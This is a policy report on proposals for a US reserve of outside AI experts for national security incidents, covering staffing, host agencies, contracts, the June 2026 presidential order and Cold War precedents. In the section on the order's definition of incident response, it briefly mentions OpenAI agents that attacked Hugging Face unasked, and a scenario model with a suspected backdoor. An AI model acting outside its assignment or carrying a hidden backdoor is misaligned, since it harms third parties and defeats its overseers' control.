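Nationality could be a bigger obstacle. Under the Riigikogu's act, foreigners may join the League as supporting members, but the League cannot call supporting members to a cyber incident under a public authority's direction. Estonia has good reason to be cautious, since it borders Russia. The same rule in an AI reserve would exclude many capable people, because AI laboratories recruit from all over the world. The EU's ownership check could have a similar effect. Most frontier AI companies are American or Chinese, so their staff could join an EU reserve for AI through their employers only if the EU treated those countries as eligible.

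### Individuals or companies

A company under contract can replace an employee who is ill or busy, and it brings its own tools and a team that has worked together before. The government can write confidentiality and response times into the contract, terms that the American proposals for contracts with AI experts also address. But the company has other customers, who will all call for help at once in a widespread incident, and the government will come first only if it has paid for priority.

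The bigger limitation is that a government can only contract for skills that companies sell. Many security companies can trace an intruder or restore a network, but far fewer could search a model for a backdoor. Most people with that skill work for AI companies, universities and a few specialist organisations such as METR. A government could contract with the specialist organisations, but they are small, and the same few researchers might already be working inside the company involved.

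Enrolling individuals reaches people whose employers would never sell their time. It also suits a field where a few people may matter more than a large workforce. But the organizers can't be sure who will come, and Estonia's experience offers no real solution.

Companies under contract are the better choice for helping organisations that an AI system has harmed, since security firms contain intrusions and restore service every day. For work on the model itself, a government would do better to enrol named individuals and clear them in advance. It could still borrow the EU's idea of converting unused days, by paying those people to spend a few days each year testing models alongside the permanent staff who would call on them in an incident.

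## Proposals for a national AI reserve corps

In November 2025, O'Brien and colleagues published a detailed plan for a National AI Reserve Corps, which would enrol named AI specialists and clear them before a crisis. Three other American groups made related proposals in 2026. In March, Salvador, Crovitz and Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that backs President Trump, proposed a part-time Tech Force Reserve in *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*. In June, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) called for a reserve with a basis in law in *America’s Military Is Racing to Integrate AI. Does It Have the Talent?* The same month, the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit that places technical experts in government, announced a privately run fellowship in *Who’s doing what on AI security in the US government?*

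| Proposal | When people serve | Where they serve | How it would start |
|---|---|---|---|
| National AI Reserve Corps (O'Brien and colleagues) | Days or weeks in a crisis, plus exercises | Any agency that needs them, through one central office | Preferably an act of Congress |
| Tech Force Reserve (Salvador and colleagues) | Part-time, up to 130 days a year | Defense Department, as a pilot | Existing powers for a small pilot, new money for a larger one |
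| Cleared AI Talent Reserve (Americans for Responsible Innovation) | At short notice in a crisis | Government service, as part of a plan for the Defense Department | The annual defence bill |
| AI Rapid Response Fellowship (Horizon Institute for Public Service) | Full time | Executive branch offices | Horizon runs it already |

### Who would serve, and on what terms

O'Brien and colleagues would recruit from AI companies, universities, non-profit research groups, independent researchers, and federally funded research and development centres such as RAND and MITRE. Company staff cover nearly the full range of skills but are the hardest to recruit. Staff at the federally funded centres are easier to call up, because many already hold security clearances, but there are too few of them to fill a corps. Citizenship also limits recruitment, because most people with AI doctorates in the United States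 come from abroad, and those who have not become citizens cannot hold a clearance.

A dedicated office inside one federal body would run the corps, perhaps under a "National AI Incident Coordinator". It would recruit and train reservists, arrange their clearances and ethics checks, and decide with other agencies where to send them. Having one office do this is an advantage over ordinary hiring, in which several agencies might bid for the same few people during a crisis.

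Reservists would be special government employees, a US legal status for temporary staff whom an agency expects to serve at most 130 days in a year. They face less strict ethics rules than regular employees, and their companies can keep paying their salaries during government service. The agency must estimate the days in good faith at the start, but someone who unexpectedly serves more than 130, as could happen in an emergency, keeps the status for the rest of that year.

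The corps would normally pay reservists at federal rates while they served, though Congress could authorise higher pay. O'Brien and colleagues want employers to make up the difference from reservists' usual pay as far as the law allows, including by continuing to grant them company shares. They suggest that the government might offer employers tax incentives or public recognition, and make it easier for reservists to get federal jobs later. These incentives are modest for a researcher whose company may pay several times the federal maximum, so the corps would depend heavily on people's wish to help.

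The plan would also give members job protection like that of military reservists, but unlike the Senate's cyber reserve bill, it does not specify the terms. An AI corps would probably need similar legislation to bind private employers.

Former officials told O'Brien and colleagues that civilian reserves are especially vulnerable to coordination failure, because the members come from different institutions and have rarely worked together or under federal command. The plan therefore includes joint exercises, perhaps twice a year, in which reservists and agencies would work through a simulated crisis and then discuss what went wrong. The office could hold these exercises alongside major AI conferences to save time for the many reservists who would already be attending, although conference centres are poorly suited to practising on classified systems.

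The plan does not set a size or budget for the corps. Congress would have to dedicate money for pay and training, and agencies that borrowed reservists could reimburse the office. Without a stated size, it is hard to judge whether the corps could handle one of the seven crises that O'Brien and colleagues imagined, let alone two at once.

### The interviews behind the plan, and a reserve that failed

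O'Brien and colleagues interviewed practitioners in government, industry, universities and non-profits. They also compared the government's hiring powers on the same questions, such as whom an agency can hire, how long hiring takes, who pays and what work the person may do. The legal comparison is more reliable than the interviews because anyone can check it against the statutes and regulations.

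The interviews are good evidence of the obstacles people see, but weaker evidence of how many specialists exist or would serve. O'Brien and colleagues had to rely on public information and on officials who were willing to talk. Companies are reluctant to disclose their expertise because doing so can reveal their commercial plans, and O'Brien and colleagues describe any map of outside experts as a best guess. Nobody in the study had to leave a job or release an employee. England's recall of retired clinicians showed that a scheme can lose many people between their offer of help and their first day at work.

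An appendix to the report describes a Cold War precedent, the National Defense Executive Reserve, a pool of volunteers, mostly business executives, who would take US government posts in a national emergency. The government never activated it. A 1983 review found low membership, uneven recruitment and training, very little money and vague job assignments. The reserve has been defunct since the end of the Cold War. Despite recent efforts to revive it, no agency had a unit in 2025.

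Both the executive reserve and the proposed AI corps rely on private-sector volunteers for an emergency that may not come for years. O'Brien and colleagues' plan would address most of the faults that the 1983 review identified by setting up a dedicated office, recruiting people for particular skills and requiring them to practise. These measures would cost money in years without a crisis, when the temptation to cut them will be strongest.

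### Which part of government should run it

O'Brien and colleagues compare four places to house the corps without choosing one. The relative strengths of these options have changed since then, judging by the Horizon Institute for Public Service's survey of federal AI security work, published in June 2026.

| Home | Case for | Case against | Position in June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House | Prestige that attracts recruits; earlier experience with technical teams | Little operational capacity; priorities change with the president | Central to AI security policy, but its cyber office has only a few dozen staff |
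| Department of Energy | Large scientific workforce; long ties with universities and industry; a role in protecting the grid | Emergency response is not its main job | New national security assignments; laboratories with supercomputers and classified facilities |
| Department of Homeland Security | Legal powers over emergencies, infrastructure and cybersecurity; experience with a surge force | Other priorities; a reputation that deters some recruits | Its cyber agency, CISA, had lost about a third of its staff in a year |
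| National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) | Home of CAISI, which knows the models and the people | Few staff, a heavy workload and little crisis experience | Only a consulting role in the president's June order on AI security |

Some researchers at frontier AI companies told O'Brien and colleagues that they, and probably their peers, would be less likely to join a programme sponsored by the Department of Homeland Security. They cited its reputation for bureaucracy and objected to some of its work. They might still help in a real emergency, but a volunteer reserve has to recruit people before one occurs. The department's responsibility for emergency response makes it seem a natural host, but CISA's loss of staff has made it a weaker one.

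Specialists respect NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and one interviewee called it the government's leading group on AI assessment, but it had only slightly more than 20 staff when O'Brien and colleagues wrote. Running a reserve could take up much of its model testers' time. CAISI's political standing has also been unstable. According to Horizon, NIST's parent agency, the Commerce Department, had a small part in the president's June directives but became more central again within weeks.

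Energy seems the best of the four. A reserve needs permanent experts to receive its members, and the national laboratories have more of them than the other candidates do. They also have secure places to work. One interviewee said that the laboratories had more AI expertise than people realise, though they too found it hard to recruit. Energy's lack of emergency experience is a weakness, but it could borrow response managers from CISA more easily than CISA could build a scientific workforce.

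Any choice of host agency could soon look out of date. Horizon notes that the Treasury had very little to do with AI policy six months before it became one of the most active departments. The power to lend reservists to any agency therefore matters more than which agency houses the office.

The two other reserve proposals centre on the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. Salvador and colleagues want a pilot there because the department is already trying to adopt AI quickly and its secretary has told it to hire through the Tech Force, a federal programme for technologists. Americans for Responsible Innovation would use the defence bill to create a reserve, and are mainly concerned with the military's ability to judge the AI systems it buys.

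Placing the corps in the military would give it access to a large budget and a bill that Congress passes every year. However, O'Brien and colleagues class only two of their seven crises as defence crises. The others involve, for example, the power grid, a pathogen or a water supply. If the Pentagon controlled the reserve, military work might compete for its members just when a civilian agency needed them. Some researchers might also object to serving the military, as some did to serving Homeland Security, though the interviews give no direct evidence that they would.

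A similar dispute has begun over testing. According to Horizon, the June order let the director of the National Security Agency decide which models are powerful enough to need special handling, while OpenAI and others argued that a civilian agency should do the evaluations. In September, Trump suggested an "AI Force" and compared it to the Space Force, a branch of the military. Graham (2026), in *Trump wants an 'AI Force.' What would that actually look like?*, reported that the president gave few details of its mission, authority or place in government, so it is unclear whether it would host a reserve, compete with one or do neither.

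### Service in a crisis or all year round

The Tech Force Reserve differs most from the other plans in that its members would help the Pentagon use AI in its everyday work, without waiting for an incident. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which manages the federal civilian workforce, announced the main Tech Force in December 2025. The program recruits cohorts of about 1,000 people to technical jobs in federal agencies for one or two years. Salvador and colleagues would add a part-time branch for people who do not want to leave their companies. Its members would also be special government employees.

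Salvador and colleagues suggest that Congress authorise $100 million for the pilot, to cover pay and security clearances. They do not say how many people this would support or for how long. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that a full-year post in the cyber reserve would cost about $440,000. At that rate, $100 million would pay for about 227 posts for a year, or roughly 450 people working 130 days each, half a working year. That would be far larger than the 30-person cyber reserve the Senate approved.

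The main Tech Force received over 35,000 expressions of interest in its first month, which is some evidence of interest in this kind of work. But these people were considering a full-time job, and expressing interest takes much less commitment than serving. It is also unclear from this figure how many of them could examine a frontier model.

An earlier proposal for regular service, the National Digital Reserve Corps, would have had members work at least 38 days a year, Federal News Network reported. That minimum matches the traditional schedule of American military reservists, one weekend a month plus two weeks a year, and is much easier to combine with another job than 130 days.

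There are good reasons to give crisis reservists some ordinary work as well as exercises. People who work for an agency every year get to know its staff and systems, and the agency learns what they can do. England's hospitals made far more use of former employees they knew than of newcomers who had passed the same checks. Regular work also lets Congress see results from its spending in a year without a crisis.

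The disadvantages grow with the number of days served. Few frontier companies would readily lend a leading researcher for half of every year. Reservists who help the Pentagon adopt AI may also have a conflict of interest, since they could be advising it on their employers' products. Diagnosing one failed model raises the same problem, but the task is shorter and narrower. A target closer to 38 days than to 130 therefore seems better, though even that may be too much for the most sought-after people.

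Horizon's AI Rapid Response Fellowship is full-time, so its fellows are not reservists. Ogar (2026) lists the terms in *Horizon Institute for Public Service AI Rapid Response Fellowship 2026 (Funded)*. Fellows typically have two to six or more years of relevant experience and earn $170,000 to $200,000 or more. Senior fellows usually have at least ten years' experience and start at $250,000. All must be US citizens, and Horizon prefers people who have held a security clearance but does not require one.

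Pay helps explain the appeal of a private programme. Salvador and colleagues put the 2025 limit on federal salaries at $195,200 for ordinary staff and $250,600 for top executives, so a senior fellow's pay starts at roughly the federal maximum. Both limits are well below the $500,000 or more that they give for a median software engineer in the AI industry.

The fellowship is quick by government standards. Horizon's regular programme trains people who are moving into public service, while the rapid version is for experienced people who want to start sooner, according to Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026). Horizon announced the rapid fellowship in June, closed applications on 22 July and planned interviews, a short work test and reference checks over the following weeks. A process that takes a month or two cannot supply people for an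 emergency that has already started. The fellows could instead be part of the core staff that a reserve needs, since they would already be working in an agency when the reservists arrived. But their number depends on Horizon's funding and on which offices agree to take them, and no public official is responsible for ensuring that the right offices are covered.

### An act of Congress or an order from the president

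The executive branch could create a reserve without waiting for Congress. O'Brien and colleagues describe how OPM could use an existing power to exempt reservists from the usual hiring competition, and a lead agency could set up the office. They prefer legislation because Congress can also set higher pay. Congress often grants such hiring powers in a sentence or two of the defence bill, as it did in 2022 when it let the State Department appoint up to 25 people to cyber posts.

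In June 2026 the president ordered the creation of a reserve of outside AI experts. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) welcomed the order but called the reserve the least durable of the new federal measures on technical talent, because it lacked its own funding and a legal basis that would survive a change of administration. ARI proposes a very similar pool of security-cleared experts from industry and universities whom the government could activate at short notice, but Congress would establish it in the defence bill and fund it.

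Congress kept funding the Medical Reserve Corps when the White House tried to end it, which gives some support to ARI's position. The Cold War executive reserve is a counterexample, since it had a basis in law for decades but still declined because agencies gave it little money and little to do. A statute without an annual budget would therefore protect an AI reserve less than ARI implies.

Waiting for a statute can also mean long delays, as the slow progress of the civilian cyber reserve showed. The defence bill may be quicker, but ARI regarded nothing in the House drafts in June as a direct and lasting answer to the shortage of AI specialists. The drafts contained broader measures on technical hiring, including a pilot to bring the Tech Force into the Defense Department.

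O'Brien and colleagues think that even a reserve created by executive action would probably need support in Congress for its office. It makes sense to start under existing powers, so that the roster includes some people with security clearances, and to seek a law and a regular budget while the president who ordered the reserve still wants it.

### Contracts as an alternative

The government could also get help from many of the same people by contracting with their employers. O'Brien and colleagues recommend this alongside the corps, partly because it serves everyone's interests better. Under a contract, the company earns money from the work instead of temporarily losing a valuable employee to the corps. The employee keeps an ordinary salary and avoids most of the ethics rules that apply to federal staff, although the government still has to check the company for conflicts of interest.

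An agency could start with its existing contracts. Some let officials redirect the work when their needs change, and the contractors' staff may already have clearances and access to government systems. O'Brien and colleagues want agencies to identify which contracts allow this and to add crisis clauses to new ones. Existing contracts are unlikely to cover the rarer skills. O'Brien and colleagues examined one government-wide contract, Alliant 2, which includes AI but is mainly for modernising agencies' computer systems.

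For those rarer skills, the government could put experts on a "zero-hour" retainer. It would grant their security clearances and issue their passes in advance, and they would bill only for hours worked. The Federal Emergency Management Agency already signs similar contracts for goods and services before disasters. In a year with few incidents, a zero-hour retainer is cheaper than the prepaid days of the EU Cybersecurity Reserve, but it gives experts little reason to stay available.

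Another option is a framework contract with several suppliers, known in the United States as an indefinite delivery, indefinite quantity contract. The government chooses the suppliers and agrees the terms in advance without fixing how much it will buy. When it needs help, it issues an order and the suppliers compete for it. Competition keeps prices down if there are enough suppliers, but there may not be enough where a handful of companies employ most of the experts.

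Speed is a bigger problem. Setting up a framework contract usually takes several months or more. Contracting experts whom O'Brien and colleagues consulted estimated that an order under an existing contract takes weeks, and sometimes one or two months. That would be fast enough for a long repair job, such as replacing a compromised model, but too slow for the first days of a power grid emergency. Agencies can skip open competition when a need is urgent and compelling, and a losing bidder's protest does not then halt the work. Other purchasing rules still apply, however, so it is uncertain how much this would help.

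Contractors also have less authority than reservists. They may not direct federal employees or make decisions reserved for the government. In the power grid crisis, a contractor could test the model and advise the task force to shut it down, but an official would have to decide. This limit is sensible, and many technical tasks fall within it, but an agency without its own AI experts could end up approving advice it cannot judge.

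O'Brien and colleagues add that joint exercises are harder to organise through contracts, and they doubt that contracts could cover every kind of specialist. They say the reserve corps may be the only one of their recommendations that could suffice alone. Contracts are probably best for bringing in whole teams for weeks or months of work, with a small corps of individuals handling the first few days and decisions that need a government official.

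### Counting the experts already in government

The cheapest recommendation, which needs no new law, is for each agency to list its own AI security experts and report the results to OPM. O'Brien and colleagues want the lists to record clearances, training and technical skills, and to identify people who understand both AI and another field such as biology or cybersecurity. Interviewees said people with top-level expertise in two such fields are extremely rare, and specialists don't have time to learn each other's technical language during a crisis.

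Agencies could finish this within months, but it may be hard. In 2023 the Government Accountability Office found that the Defense Department had significant trouble determining the state of its own AI workforce. The lists would also go out of date quickly as people changed jobs, so OPM would need to keep asking for updates.

An inventory would show which skills the government lacks, so it is worth doing before anyone sets the size of a corps. It could also cover people who can still do essential jobs, whom none of these proposals include. In *Preparedness for the AI Era Requires a Reserve of Critical Workers*, Price (2026) calls these people a "reserve" and warns that training for their jobs could collapse if employers assume that AI will soon take over the work for good. They would matter in an AI incident too, because AI specialists can safely disconnect a compromised model from the power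 grid only if enough operators still know how to run the grid without it.

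## The AI National Security Strategic Reserve ordered in June 2026

On 5 June 2026, President Trump gave the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) 120 days, until 3 October, to "initiate efforts to establish" an AI National Security Strategic Reserve of outside AI experts. The order is a single sentence, section 5(b) of the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which sets AI policy for the military, the intelligence agencies and other national security bodies. Almost two months after the deadline, OPM mistakenly put a draft recruitment site online, which gave a first indication of how the reserve might work.

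### What the order settles

OPM leads the work in coordination with the Secretary of Homeland Security. It must also consult the Defense and Energy Departments, the intelligence agencies, the White House budget office and several presidential advisers. Members must come from outside government and will support federal work on "AI national security issues, as needed".

The president set no size or budget for the reserve and did not name anyone to decide when to call up its members. The memorandum has no rules on pay, length of service, security clearances or conflicts of interest, and it does not require employers to release members. It defines eleven terms but does not define "AI national security issues".

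OPM only had to begin work on the reserve within 120 days, while other officials had the same period to "develop and implement" a training curriculum and to submit methods for testing AI systems to the White House for review. OPM did not have to report its progress to anyone, so a few meetings before the 3 October deadline would arguably have been enough. Outsiders could not have enforced the deadline in court, because section 7(c) rules out any enforceable rights. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) refers to "establishing" a reserve of top non-governmental experts, which overstates what the president ordered.

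It is also unclear whom "non-governmental" covers. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI*, takes it to mean private-sector talent, but the term would also cover university researchers. National laboratory staff are a harder case because most work for contractors that run the laboratories for the government. A narrow reading would exclude them, although many already hold clearances.

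O'Brien and colleagues compared four possible homes for a reserve, and OPM was not one of them. OPM knows federal hiring law better than any of the four, but it has no AI laboratory and no role in emergencies. Another agency would have to decide which specialists an incident requires and supervise them when they arrive. CAISI could help choose the specialists, but OPM is not required to consult CAISI's parent, the Commerce Department. OPM can still ask CAISI for advice, and would be wise to do so.

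### A definition of "AI incident response" with no use

The White House memorandum defines "AI incident response" as preparing for, detecting, analysing, fixing and recovering from a drop in an AI system's performance or the loss or "spillage" of data. Spillage is the government's term for sensitive data ending up on a system not cleared to hold it. The definition covers deliberate and accidental causes, including technical malfunctions and adversarial attacks.

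This definition fits the power grid scenario well, because a suspected backdoor had made the model worse at spotting intrusions. It fits the real incidents of 2026 less well. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face had not lost performance, and they were very good at something nobody had asked them to do. A lawyer could argue that this was a technical malfunction, but the definition treats malfunctions as a kind of degraded performance or data loss. It would not cover a criminal's use of a normally working model to design a pathogen.

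The gap may have no practical effect, because the phrase "AI incident response" appears nowhere else in the published text. The phrase may be left over from an earlier draft, or it may matter in the classified annex that the president ordered to be completed within 90 days.

The order does not restrict the reserve to incidents. The reserve appears in a section titled "Building Capacity for AI Adoption", and "AI national security issues" could include a compromised model, a rival country's chips or the choice of a model for the army to buy. An agency short of AI staff needs buying advice far more often than an emergency team. Without a rule on when to activate the reserve, this routine work could take up the time members had set aside for a crisis.

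### The scout.gov draft

On 1 December, OPM published a draft recruitment site, scout.gov, and soon took it offline. The Washington Sun obtained screenshots and broke the story. *Trump team accidentally leaks website for DOGE style AI emergency* (Wolfram, 2026) summarises the Sun's report. It carries a notice that AI may have helped to prepare the article, so its quotations are more dependable than its paraphrases. An OPM spokesperson told the Sun that staff had published the draft in error, but that it did reflect the president's order.

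OPM sought technology workers at private companies who would keep their jobs and advise the Defense Department during emergencies. They would explain to federal leaders where advanced models are reliable, where they fail and how those limits affect critical systems. Applicants had to be US citizens with security clearances. Recruits would probably become special government employees, the temporary status that O'Brien and colleagues had also proposed.

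It is uncertain whether members would be paid. Wolfram calls them volunteers, and a lawyer interviewed by the Sun warned that unpaid roles still carry strict rules. But special government employees can serve with or without pay, and neither remark shows that OPM has decided whether to pay members.

The tasks in the draft are mostly advisory. The reported parts don't mention repair work, which O'Brien and colleagues also wanted reservists to do, or the access to a model's weights and training records that it requires.

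The draft would send members to the Defense Department, which is odd because the president told OPM to coordinate with Homeland Security and only to consult Defense. If that is the whole plan, a civilian agency facing a power grid or water supply failure would have to borrow reservists from the military. But the draft may describe only the first of several placements, and OPM could extend the reserve to other agencies without a new order.

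The clearance requirement could mean that applicants must already hold a clearance, or that OPM will sponsor new ones. If they must already hold one, OPM could fill a roster fairly quickly, mainly with former officials and people from defence contractors, but many researchers at frontier AI companies have never needed a clearance and would be ineligible. If OPM sponsors new clearances, it could recruit those researchers too, but they would have to wait to be cleared.

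According to the draft, OPM was also still working out conflict-of-interest rules with federal ethics officials, although officials said that members would never advise on matters tied to their own employers. Taken literally, that would bar an OpenAI engineer from advising on a failing OpenAI model, the system the engineer knows best. Until OPM publishes the rules, a researcher who owns shares in an AI company cannot tell what joining would involve.

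Dan Meyer, a partner at the law firm Tully Rinckey, doubted that the arrangement would run smoothly, saying, "It has been tried, and it has been difficult." Many staff at the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), Elon Musk's 2025 cost-cutting project, had the same legal status, and their ethics arrangements drew heavy scrutiny. The association with DOGE could put off some of the researchers OPM wants, though nobody has surveyed them.

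The president had required OPM only to begin work by October. The mistaken publication shows that it had done so, but not that anyone has joined the reserve.

### Money and permanence

The White House made the whole memorandum subject to the availability of appropriations and assigned no money to the reserve. OPM could probably make a small start from its existing budget, especially if members serve unpaid. The main cost would then be the permanent staff who recruit members and arrange their clearances. For the proposed cyber reserve, the Congressional Budget Office estimated that ten such employees would cost $2 million or more a year. That is a small sum by federal standards, but without an appropriation OPM would have to take the money from other work.

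The memorandum itself supports ARI's warning that the reserve might not survive a change of president. Section 3(f) cancels National Security Memorandum-25, the Biden administration's policy on the same subject, which had lasted about 20 months. A new president could cancel the reserve the same way, without a vote in Congress.

Three days after Trump signed the order, Small Wars Journal (2026) called the reserve "novel and untested" and expected problems with clearance times, intellectual property and competition from private-sector pay. The reserve is untested, but it is less novel than the journal suggests because the Cold War executive reserve preceded it. Like that earlier reserve, it so far lacks money and clear jobs.

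### Advisers and the staff who left

Loren DeJonge Schulman of the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, told the Sun that the government needs more than a temporary "band aid" of outside advisers. More than 1,000 people had left CISA, and the administration had pushed out thousands of other technology workers. Part-time advisers are much less useful if nobody inside an agency can spot a weakness and act on their advice.

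Some of the losses were in teams that could have taken in reservists. Nextgov/FCW's *Trump admin launches US Tech Force to recruit temporary workers* (2025) reports that the government dismantled 18F, its in-house technology consultancy, in March 2025. The Defense Digital Service, which did similar work at the Pentagon, closed after mass resignations. If the reserve serves the Defense Department, its members won't have that team to work with. Donald Moynihan, a professor of public policy at the University of Michigan, argued that the government's shortage of technologists was partly its own doing, because DOGE had driven out talented people.

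The reserve's supporters can reasonably reply that it was never meant to replace permanent staff. ARI sees the order as an implicit admission that the government cannot permanently employ all the AI talent a crisis would require, which would have been true before the cuts as well. In section 5(a), the president also told agencies to use special hiring and pay powers to recruit technical AI staff. Schulman's criticism is therefore strongest as an objection to timing. The administration is recruiting outside advisers before it has rebuilt the teams that would use them, and its main effort to rebuild those teams also relies on temporary staff.

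### The Tech Force

That effort, the US Tech Force, differs from the reserve in most respects. But OPM runs both, so the Tech Force's progress is the best evidence of how quickly OPM can bring technologists into government.

| | Strategic Reserve, as drafted | Tech Force |
|---|---|---|
| Members | Private-sector technology workers with clearances | Mostly engineers early in their careers |
| Service | On call, alongside an ordinary job | Full time for two years |
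| Work | Advising the Defense Department in emergencies | Technical projects in many agencies |
| Pay | Unclear | About $150,000 to $200,000 a year |
| Size | No known target | Target of 1,000; about 500 by November 2026 |

OPM's director, Scott Kupor, had hoped to hire the first 1,000 people as early as the end of March 2026. By May the programme had made 180 to 200 hires, but only 10 people had started work, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Tech Force set out to hire 1,000 technologists last year* (2026). About 500 had started by 17 November, according to Robles's *Kupor teases department-specific Tech Force tracks* (2026), so roughly 80 people a month started work between May and November. That is a respectable pace after a very slow start, but OPM was still at half its target almost eight months after Kupor's hoped-for date.

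Most of the delay came after OPM had found the candidates. OPM tested and screened them centrally, but agencies were not used to hiring from a shared list. Personnel officers were also unsure whether they had to give priority to laid-off federal employees, as they do for many other vacancies. They did not, because OPM was using a different hiring authority. Eric Sidle, the chief information officer at the housing department, praised OPM and attributed the delay to personnel offices that had other priorities.

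*US Tech Force*, an analysis from the Institute for Law & AI, identifies the same weakness in the design. OPM finds the fellows, but other agencies have to hire, onboard and fund them. The analysis suggests that Congress give agencies money for this, and that agencies use interim clearances to avoid months of waiting.

The reserve could easily have the same problem, since OPM would recruit the members and the Defense Department would use them. England's recall of retired clinicians lost many people at a similar handover between the national scheme and local hospitals. Slow paperwork does little harm in a reserve if it is finished before the emergency begins, so OPM would need to complete each appointment in advance. If OPM only kept a list of people who had passed a first screening, the slowest steps would still have to be done during the crisis.

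Tech Force fellows could not do the reserve's work. The first to join OPM had graduated from college the year before, and one person familiar with the programme told Nextgov/FCW that applicants lacked the usual experience for their pay grade. Fellows could still help reservists when they arrive, because they work in agencies every day and learn their systems. But the programme's 500 people had replaced about one in 40 of the almost 20,000 technology workers who left in 2025, and OPM does not necessarily expect them to stay after two years. The older US Digital Corps was designed to lead to permanent jobs, but by May 2026 it had not taken on a new class since Trump returned to office.

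The programme's managers are closer to the people a reserve would want. About 40 companies, including Amazon Web Services and Nvidia, agreed to train fellows and to provide managers, who would take leave to work in government. In March the Justice Department approved a plan that let these managers keep their deferred pay from their companies, an arrangement that worried ethics experts. Even so, by May only three or four managers were in the process of joining. This suggests that a reserve might also struggle to recruit experienced company staff, but the evidence is weak because a long leave of absence is much more to ask than a few days in an emergency.

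OPM has since begun to tailor the programme to particular departments. Its *War Force to Recruit Top Engineers to Enhance American Military Technological Dominance* announced a separate recruiting track for software engineers at the Defense Department. With the reserve, the Pentagon would have two new sources of technologists through OPM. Civilian agencies that run or protect critical infrastructure would have no AI reserve of their own.

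### The 2027 defence bill

Congress could use the defence bill for fiscal year 2027 to fund the reserve and give it a firmer legal basis. Judging by ARI's review, the House drafts of June 2026 did neither. Their closest provisions concern ordinary hiring. Section 1106 would start a pilot to bring the Tech Force into the Defense Department, selecting people by testing their skills instead of checking their credentials. Section 1108 would start a pilot for quickly recruiting talent in critical technologies, with AI first on the list.

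The skills tests in section 1106 would also be useful to a reserve, because AI specialists have no equivalent of a medical licence. Section 834 would require officials in critical purchasing jobs to demonstrate their proficiency, including in AI, and completing a course would not be enough. These officials would be better able to judge a reservist's advice, but neither section would put outside experts on call.

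*Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) reports that by mid-October the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the bill. The two chambers can still change the text when they negotiate a final act, so the June drafts do not rule out a reserve. The final act could authorise a reserve without funding it, because the defence bill sets policy and spending limits, while Congress provides the money in separate appropriations bills.

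## Company staff serving in government reserves

The US government has borrowed company staff before, on terms like those in the draft plan for the AI reserve. The National Defense Executive Reserve, created in 1956, trained business executives for senior posts in an emergency. The Army Reserve's Detachment 201 has commissioned technology executives as part-time officers since June 2025. Elon Musk's DOGE placed many of its people in agencies in 2025 as special government employees, the status that OPM would probably use for the AI reserve.

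| Arrangement | Private ties members kept | What members could do |
|---|---|---|
| National Defense Executive Reserve | Their ordinary jobs, until an emergency | Train for a government post |
| Detachment 201 | Their jobs and shares | Advise Army leaders, but not choose suppliers |
| DOGE | In some cases, their jobs and shares | Work inside agencies, sometimes with access to sensitive computer systems |

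### Executives who waited for an emergency

In both world wars, the government hired business executives for a token dollar a year, and many stayed on their companies' payrolls. In January 1942, a Senate committee led by Harry Truman criticised the practice because its members doubted that these men could set aside the interests of the companies that paid them. Donald Nelson, who had just taken charge of war production, replied that he could not get enough experts any other way. Many had mortgages and other commitments that a government salary would not cover. Truman disliked the practice but let it continue.

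Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, early in the Korean War, to give the president powers over industry for national defence. In *Executive Order 10660*, Eisenhower (1956) used the Act to set up a reserve of people from business and government who would train to fill executive positions in an emergency. The director of the Office of Defense Mobilization ran the programme, chose which agencies could form units and reported to the president every year. The order gave no target for the reserve's size.

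To limit conflicts of interest, Eisenhower's order allowed reservists only to train until an emergency came, and barred them from acting or advising on any matter pending before an agency. In return, it exempted those who were not full-time officials from several conflict-of-interest laws, including limits on outside pay, but only for the training. It left open which rules would apply once a reservist took up an emergency post, when conflicts would matter most.

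This rule made a conflict unlikely, but it also left reservists with nothing useful to do in ordinary years, which may partly explain why the programme had declined by the 1983 review. It cannot be the whole explanation, since military reservists also spend most of their service training. But they train on a fixed schedule and are paid for it, and their units have permanent staff.

The government never activated the executive reserve, so the reserve provided training and lists of names but no emergency service. There is no demonstrated harm from its members' company ties, though executives could have made valuable contacts during training. The lack of demonstrated harm is weak evidence that the safeguards worked, because nobody tested them.

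### The executive reserve's legal position today

The reserve still exists in law. Executive Order 12919, issued in 1994, kept it open to recognised experts from the private sector and government, except full-time federal employees. Executive Order 13603, which replaced that order in 2012, made the Department of Homeland Security responsible for guidance on the programme.

Congress had already narrowed the reserve in 2009. According to the legal notes reproduced by CustomsMobile, it limited reservists' employment to a "national defense emergency", where the Act had previously referred to any emergency. It also removed the president's power to exempt reservists from the old conflict-of-interest laws, so an executive who joined today could not count on the exemption that Eisenhower gave.

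The Pentagon now appears to be recruiting. The Department of War's page *National Defense Executive Reserve (NDER)* invites senior civilian experts to express interest by email. It describes members as already on call to give strategic advice and rapid support, but gives no membership figure. O'Brien and colleagues found that no agency had an NDER unit in 2025, so the page may describe a programme that the department hopes to have.

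The legal basis is also temporary. Most of the Defense Production Act expires unless Congress renews it, and it lapsed in October and November 2025, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense. Congress has since renewed it for months at a time. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026) records an extension to 30 September 2026. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), part of a stopgap funding law, moved the date to 11 December, and GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* reported that the president signed the law in early September. In October, Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) described new spending under the Act on a gas pipeline and power lines.

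In April, the House Financial Services Committee voted 41 to 0 for a bill that would renew the Act for longer, to 2031, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). By August, no senator had introduced a matching bill.

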